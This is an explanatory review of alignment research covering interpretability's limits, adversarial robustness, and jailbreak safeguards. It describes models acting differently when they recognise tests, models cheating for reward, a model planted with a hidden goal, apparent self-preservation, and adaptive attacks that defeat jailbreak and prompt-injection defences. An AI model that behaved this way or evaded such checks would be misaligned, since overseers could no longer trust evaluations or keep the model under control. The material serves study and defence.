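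Explaining more of the variance may not help much either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so the true features were known. In the conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real network, but the result shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

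Many features in the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Another problem was that single features split into several.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | About 1 million | 1 |
| About 4 million | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| About 34 million | About 12 million | 11 |

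Bricken and colleagues had seen the same splitting. They conjectured that there is an ideal list of features, and that a small dictionary summarises it in less detail. If they are right, the exact number of features matters less than it seems. But nobody knows how long the ideal list is, and Templeton and colleagues could not say how they would recognise a complete one.

Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a sentence about elephants contains "animal" at strength 3 and "elephant" at strength 4, in perpendicular directions. Using a separate feature for each incurs a sparsity penalty of 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. A single feature that points along the combined direction reconstructs the activation equally well and incurs only 5λ, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Training therefore favours an elephant feature that includes "animal", and the animal feature doesn't activate on elephants. Someone reading the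 list would see an animal feature and have no reason to suspect that it misses elephants. A deception feature could likewise miss cases that a narrower feature had absorbed.

Some concepts had no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept got a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to include every feature, and that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

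In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would mean Anthropic had found about 3% of them. His figure seems to include the dead features, though, and with only the 12 million live ones the share is nearer 1%.

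### Tracing circuits

A list of features doesn't show how they interact, and a model's behaviour depends on those interactions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* presents a method for studying them. Researchers replace some of the network's components with more readable ones trained to imitate them, then run a prompt and graph which features led to which. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin.

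A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), estimated that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When Anthropic released its tools to the public, its *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

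### Why a partial list cannot show that something is absent

A researcher can prove that a model represents something by finding one feature for it, but proving that it doesn't requires knowing that the list of features is complete. An auditor who relied on the largest dictionary would wrongly conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet has no knowledge of a dozen or so London boroughs, because the dictionary has no features for them.

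Even a list of 99% of a model's features would leave out ten million if the model had a billion. Dictionaries miss rare concepts first, so one trained on ordinary text would probably miss a motive that becomes active only in unusual circumstances, such as when a model's input suggests that nobody is watching.

Even with a complete list of features, an auditor would have to rule out combinations of features as well as single ones. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a model can represent a concept by combining features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, so the model doesn't need a separate feature for it.

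Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once thought that researchers might understand everything important in a model, but he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this ambition had not worked out well. He no longer expects anyone to understand a model so fully that the unexplained part is too small to hide deception. He doesn't think other methods can rule out deception either, and compared doing so to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. But he warned against giving up on the field or drastically cutting investment in it. He now sees a high chance that it will be moderately useful, whereas he used to see a low chance that it would be enormously useful.

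Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, never thought completeness mattered much. In an online exchange about Google DeepMind's results, he agreed that many people had valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety" and had good reason to reconsider. But he thought an exhaustive and exact account might be worth little more than a rough one. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already, a claim that researchers can test.

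### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those inside a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, the small classifiers that researchers also use to look for latent knowledge.

The researchers used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, and trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests in jailbreaks, and others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but innocent requests that the detectors hadn't seen. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on these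 new prompts than an ordinary probe, which can rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The ordinary probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Detectors that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, they fitted those examples but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

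Another measurement tests completeness more directly. The team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe's AUROC was about 0.05 lower, meaning the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the activations' information about harmful intent.

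Marks objected that comparing detectors was not a fair test of whether a dictionary is complete, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better. This seems right, since what counts as "harmful intent" may depend on who does the labelling, so a network needn't have a single feature for it. But Nanda replied that developers care about harmful intent, and that a large gap means the dictionaries failed to isolate the right concept, whatever the reason. He also said the result was only one of several that changed his mind. Marks's objection doesn't address the loss of information in the reconstruction.

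Other researchers reached similar conclusions on other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used features to classify text, find misleading patterns in data and spot poor-quality datasets, and simpler methods matched their results. Features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

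Researchers can also use features to change a model's behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening the features involved in refusing requests made the model better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even with harmless inputs.

The success of linear probes is good news for safety, because they take little enough compute to run on every request. But they don't replace a list of every feature, because they need labelled examples and so can find only what their makers already suspect. Nanda also warned that the near-perfect score would impress people more than it should, because attackers have had little chance to try to fool these probes.

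### Finding one thing that matters

Sparse autoencoders have done better at discovery, where a researcher doesn't know what to look for and one good clue may be enough. For example, Smith and colleagues found in their own data that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the ordinary probe, so the published comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed.

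The most impressive case is an auditing game at Anthropic, in which Marks and his colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and gave it to several teams of researchers, only some of which had a sparse autoencoder. By Nanda's account, most of the teams found the goal, and one team with the autoencoder won so easily that its member in New York had finished before its members on the Pacific coast started work. Yet Marks later said that searching the model's training data by meaning, which needs no access to the model's internals, was a good baseline in the same game. He took this as evidence that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than he had believed.

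Researchers have also used model internals to find knowledge that people lacked. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters, who felt they had learned something new. Nanda said this was the only such example he knew of, and thought chess was an easier case than most subjects. The work achieved a small part of what ARC wanted from eliciting latent knowledge.

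Investigating a model can ease concerns about it as well as confirm them. Nanda's team examined a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was confused. That finding helps a company decide how worried to be, and it required explaining only one incident, without listing every feature in the model.

### The 2027 target

In his essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that finds a wide range of faults even in very advanced models. He feared this might be too slow because he thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

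As of December 2026, Amodei's target date is either weeks or a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start of the year or the end. The target doesn't require a full list of features, so the gaps in the dictionaries don't rule it out. But Amodei did not say which problems count, what share is "most" or how many false alarms a reliable method may raise. A proper test would need many models with different planted faults, some clean models, and auditors who don't know which is which. If auditors caught 40 of 50 faults, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 67% and 89%, which would be fair evidence for "most". The auditing game was a test of this kind with one model and one fault. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

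The target is still open, so it can't be judged yet. Based on public evidence, Anthropic probably can't show that it has met the target, though it may have better unpublished results.

After four years, researchers have not met the 2022 aim of listing every feature. The by-products of their work are a convincing account of why neurons have mixed meanings, a method that finds millions of readable features, and a useful way to generate hunches about a model or a dataset. They don't have a complete list for any language model, or a way to tell whether a list is complete. Google DeepMind's team has made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and newer tools that describe activations in words don't try to produce a list.

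## A decade of work on adversarial robustness

Researchers on adversarial robustness chose a much smaller worst-case problem than interpretability researchers, who hoped that a complete list of features would support claims about everything a model might do. The smaller problem had an exact definition and a public scoreboard. Work on it began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. Networks with different numbers of layers or different training data often misclassified the same altered pictures, which the paper called adversarial examples, so bad luck in training one network could not explain the errors.

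The field set out to build classifiers that no small change to the input can fool. Its standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 brightness values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. In the most common version, the attacker may change every value by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every allowed change. Researchers cannot try every such change, so they run the best attacks they have, and the true figure may be lower than the one they report.

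### A small model of worst-case reliability

Adversarial robustness appealed to safety researchers because the set of inputs is small and precisely defined. If nobody can make a network reliable on slightly altered photographs, guaranteeing that a language model will never help build a weapon, whatever anyone types, looks far out of reach. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment" and warn that getting the right behaviour across all possible images and texts may be harder still.

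Others doubted that resisting tiny changes to an image resembled the real security problem. In 2018 Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible. For example, somebody who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or choose a different picture. On this view, a network that fails a test with invisible changes is unsafe, but passing the test is only weak evidence that it is safe.

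### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow had helped write the best-known early explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and a positive total means "cat". To lower the total, an attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255, or about 0.031. Every change then pushes the same way. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the total moves by

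ε·m·n = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46, so the classifier no longer calls it a cat. If the attacker had raised or lowered each value at random by the same amount, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically have moved by only about 0.017. This is why a network can cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack. The effect also grows with the size of the picture. With the same weights, the score of a photograph with 150,528 values, a common size for larger networks, would shift by about 47.

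Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave nearly linearly because engineers design them to be easy to train. Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples geometrically. Photographs of cats vary along roughly 10 to 20 independent dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats, most of which look like noise to a person, vary along about 3,060 of a possible 3,072. They fill so much of the space of images that almost any picture has one nearby. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer of these dimensions, but even the best had far more than the 10 to 20 for cat photographs.

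### Training against an attacker

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with a fast, one-step attack on handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that networks trained this way against larger changes to the image could resist the one-step attack and still fail completely against one that took several smaller steps.

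They wrote the goal as a contest between the network and its attacker:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label and S is the set of allowed changes δ. For each training picture, the inner part of the formula looks for the change that produces the highest loss L, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. A small enough loss on the worst change guarantees that no allowed change fools the network.

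The inner part, finding the worst allowed change, is difficult because nobody can do it exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by starting from a random allowed change and taking several small steps that raise the loss, returning to the limit whenever a step went past it. They repeated this search 100,000 times on sample pictures and always ended with similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack that follows the slope of the loss would do much better.

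In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", Madry and his colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". Their digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 they reached 45.8%, which they called far from satisfactory. They believed that more work in the same direction would produce robust networks for that dataset too.

### What the scoreboard shows

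RobustBench, the leaderboard for this work, scores defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Most of the later gains came from adversarial training on far more images, generated by other AI models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a score of 73.7% this way in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *MeanSparse* (2024) then produced the current leader by adding a step after training that blocks small variations in a network's activations around their average.

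| Network | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical network with no defence | – | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% (their own test) |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The defended networks have improved on both measures, but they still make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than undefended networks do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with undefended networks. The best undefended network classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the most robust defended network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on the same unaltered pictures. Part of that gap exists because the defended networks use older designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar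 design, they lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the ten most robust networks trail the best undefended one by about 13 points, even though attackers may change each pixel value only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

The cost in data and computing has grown much faster than the scores. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the number of real training pictures in CIFAR-10, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They then estimated how much further the same recipe could go. With perfect synthetic pictures, their formula for the loss is

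L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants fitted to their experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but E stays. They put the resulting ceiling at about 90% robust accuracy, and estimated that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

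People seem to have a similar ceiling. Three of the researchers judged the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their network. Counting the other pictures as correct, they would have scored about 90% on average. GPT-4 also judged the pictures, and the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had erased the original object or turned it into something else. Without those pictures, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The test was small and the attacks targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. It does suggest that the realistic target for the field is 90%, not 100%, and that the leading network is about 15 points short of it.

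The best results also seem to be improving more slowly. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel examined in July 2026 was newer than 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still reports steady improvements from reusing the internal activations of image generators, but its method adds to the 2017 recipe rather than replacing it.

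### Audits of published defences

Adversarial training has outlasted a much larger group of proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradients that attackers follow to find misclassified images, for example by adding randomness. This blocked the usual way of finding those images but did not remove them.

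Once the auditors built attacks suited to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In those six cases, accuracy fell to 9% or less under attacks that stayed within the limits the defenders had set. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy, close to what they had reported. The audit also listed warning signs that defenders could check for themselves. For example, an attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so one that sometimes fails is faulty.

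Flawed evaluations continued after the audit. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, one of the three auditors, described spending two months with Mądry and two others breaking thirteen more defences, even though many of the defenders had by then tried to design attacks against their own work. The four chose these defences because they were instructive, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the field. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing checks would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

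Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent language-model defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attack succeeded. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them, and human testers succeeded in every scenario.

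Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A researcher who tests a defence only against existing attacks learns little about how it will hold up against new ones, and has a strong incentive to stop testing once the results look good.

### Guarantees and their size

Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact guarantee in 2019. It works as follows:

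1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common answer.
3. Work out p, a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get that answer.
4. If p is above one half, no change of length less than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

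The proof works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so a clear majority remains a majority. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, R is 0.32.

A radius of 0.32 is small. Attackers on CIFAR-10 can change each of an image's 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255, which gives a total change of length 1.74. A radius of 0.32, spread evenly, allows only about 1.5 steps per value. Even if the classifier gave 100,000 noisy copies the same label, R would be about 0.95, or 4.4 steps per value. Stronger noise would enlarge the radius but also make the picture harder to classify.

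The allowance shrinks further on larger photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71%. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, alters each by a third of one brightness step. The attacker can concentrate the change in fewer values, but the guarantee still covers far less than the full range of changes people would not notice. Certified defences do provide a proof that no later audit can overturn, but Huang and colleagues add that they often take much longer to run, or resist actual attacks less well than adversarial training does.

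### Go programs that stayed beatable

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that a very capable system can lack robustness even in a game with fixed rules, where it can practise against opponents. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It won because KataGo could fail to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

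Once the weakness was public, KataGo's developers trained it on positions of that kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defended programs could beat the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

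The failure to fix KataGo is worse news for safety than the CIFAR-10 scores. Nobody limited the attacker to invisible changes, so Gilmer and Goodfellow's objection does not apply. The developers knew exactly what the weakness was, could generate as many examples of it as they liked, and had a program that was superhuman on average, yet they could not train the weakness away. However, KataGo has to play a move in every position, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request that looks suspicious.

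### Safeguards on language models

That option to refuse is the basis of the most successful safeguards so far. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Anthropic in which separate models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They trained these classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any dangerous request and could help someone through a long process such as making an illegal substance.

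Testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers to most of the test questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. An improved version raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. These two results are often quoted together, but they describe different versions. Anthropic then opened the improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

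Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) report a third version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A check that uses little compute reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. The system includes linear probes, the same simple tool that outperformed sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got all eight answers in the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers included the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

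Safeguards that rely on the model's own judgement have done much worse. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defences against leaks in campaigns of up to 500 rounds. Every defence that depended on the model eventually failed, though the strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. A short test would have made the failed defences look safe too, so any reported failure rate should include the length of testing.

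### Carlini's verdict and the case for layers

Carlini, who has broken more of the field's defences than almost anyone, has judged it harshly for years. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he compared three years of improvement in AI-generated pictures with six years of work on adversarial examples and asked, "Have we even made any progress?" Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues likewise wrote in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that the development of defences "has stalled" while new attacks keep coming.

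Carlini also helped write the most pessimistic assessment of work on language models, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the field failed at a well-defined problem and then moved on to a vaguer one. With images, researchers could state what the attacker may do and count the errors. With language models, the attacker may type anything, and someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. The judge is often another language model, which an attack can also fool. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. The paper warns that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. The 2026 version is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

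Rando and colleagues also record the opposing views. Preventing one kind of behaviour may be simpler than classifying every picture correctly, since a system can refuse whenever it is unsure. Several imperfect defences together may also make a successful attack unlikely enough for practical purposes. Makers of safes already rate them by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar with tools. The best evidence for this view comes from the UK AI Security Institute. It reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

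Having to spend seven hours will deter most people who would misuse a chatbot on impulse, but not a determined group, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on to thousands. Companies can respond by watching for it, closing accounts and updating their classifiers, but only while the model stays on their own servers, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

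Carlini's own 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, give three separate reasons for studying the subject: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. Layered safeguards have clearly improved robustness against practical attacks, so "not making any progress" is too strong. But they provide no worst-case guarantee, which is what alignment researchers wanted from the problem. The safeguards deter people by making attacks take more time and effort, but they are much less reassuring if the failure comes from the model itself, in some rare situation that no tester tried.

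The original goal is therefore rated "met in a restricted setting". Proofs of robustness exist for very small changes, and adversarial training works well on handwritten digits. But on CIFAR-10 the best network still fails on a quarter of attacked pictures, nine years after Mądry and colleagues thought robust networks were within reach. The classifier safeguards had a narrower goal, to show that a company can block universal jailbreaks with acceptable drawbacks. The 2026 version has met that goal so far, though it has had less than half as many hours of reported testing as the version the public broke.

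## How agendas changed their goals after setbacks

Few alignment agendas kept their original goals. Robustness researchers, for example, moved from studying altered photographs to studying chatbots. When a goal proves too hard, researchers can narrow it to a testable part, as ARC did when it moved from a general theory of heuristic arguments to estimating a network's average output. They can replace it with a goal they consider more useful, even if reaching the new one would not achieve the old one. They can abandon it, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. They can also keep the name of the work while changing its content, which outsiders easily miss because nobody announces the change.

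Any of these changes can mean that the researchers learned something or that they are making excuses.

### Lakatos's test

Around 1970, Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, suggested a way to judge whether such changes are reasonable. He observed that scientists rarely drop a theory at the first contrary result. They protect its central claims by revising secondary assumptions, which he thought was reasonable as long as the revisions were productive. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures.

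Astronomers made a progressive change when they kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus, because they could then predict where to look for Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. A supporter of Newton could have saved the theory by saying that Vulcan was too small to see, but that would not have predicted anything.

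Alignment researchers try to develop methods as well as make predictions, so a new method should count alongside a confirmed prediction. A revised goal passes if it leads to a result that the old goal would not have produced and that the researchers could have failed to get. To check this, an outsider needs dated records of the old goal, the setback, the new goal and what the group expected from it. The group also has to publish its failures, because otherwise it can present whatever it found as what it was looking for.

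Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme might recover, and he set no deadline for recovery. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use the test to decide when to abandon a programme. The test is therefore more useful for judging what a group has done than for deciding what it should do next.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They named both the old goal and the new one, which makes this an unusually good case for judging an agenda against its own stated goals.

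Some interpretability researchers were disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability, both their own and other people's. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when a researcher switches off one of their components, so switching it off does not cleanly show what it normally does. Newer models were harder still to study because they reasoned at length in text, used tools and chose their words partly at random. But researchers could also test new questions on these models, because the models had begun to recognise tests and to cheat for reward without anyone planting the behaviour.

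The team also blamed the way it measured progress. For much of 2024 it had tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. It learned more by comparing them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the results were mostly negative.

Under the new approach, each project has a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for AGI, and a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, researchers who can find a planted goal in a current model may be better prepared to find hidden goals in future ones. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe.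 They can explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

Nanda and his colleagues warned that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without writing them. They also allowed researchers to choose a proxy task after having an insight. By Lakatos's standard, this is acceptable only if the researchers don't already know the task's result.

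### What the Claude Sonnet 4.5 example supports

The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user. The difference gave them a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction from the activations while the model worked, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

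Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

The 8% figure needs some caution because the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case steering could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and his colleagues raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested the technique in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering then made it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use, even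 though they had built the direction from the model before that training. This is good support for the technique, though the planted habit was harmless and a dangerous one might be harder to remove.

The example gives weaker support to the team's advice on how to choose projects. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking that people were really using it, rather than with a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind's own account, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. Nanda and his colleagues replied that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can reasonably explore more freely than most.

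They nevertheless asked other interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, to adopt their approach. They didn't ask for ambitious work to stop, and called it "one bet among several". They answered "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't you just giving up?", accepting that they had given up on complete reverse-engineering but did not think making AGI safe required it. The old goal therefore counts as **replaced**.

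### The case for understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argued that this approach would lead researchers to stop pursuing understanding. An interpretability method can be judged by what it teaches people about a model or by how much it improves a measurable result. Researchers who use both standards will tend to drop the first, because the second is easier to assess. Suppose a method that reveals how a model detects lies scores 94% and a simple probe scores 95%. Researchers who follow the scores will choose the probe, although it teaches them almost nothing.

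Nanda and his colleagues had already partly answered this, since a proxy task can test understanding. For instance, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest prompt change that will stop it. But Nanda's group also wanted to judge ambitious work by its practical results on tasks, which disadvantages a project that might take ten years to produce any.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises the more technical objection that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. ARC's human simulator is one such mechanism.

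Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the emphasis on usefulness in a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and his colleagues agreed that some people should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many interpretability researchers were already doing so.

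Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made the fullest case for continuing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the announcement. He compared testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, which yields a few clues at a time, and looking inside the model to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argued that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

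Gao argued that ambitious work does have a good measure of progress. Researchers can switch off everything outside a proposed circuit, the set of components they think produces a behaviour, and check whether the model still performs. In 2022 the circuit for one simple behaviour in a language model included more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. Gao's team has since found circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

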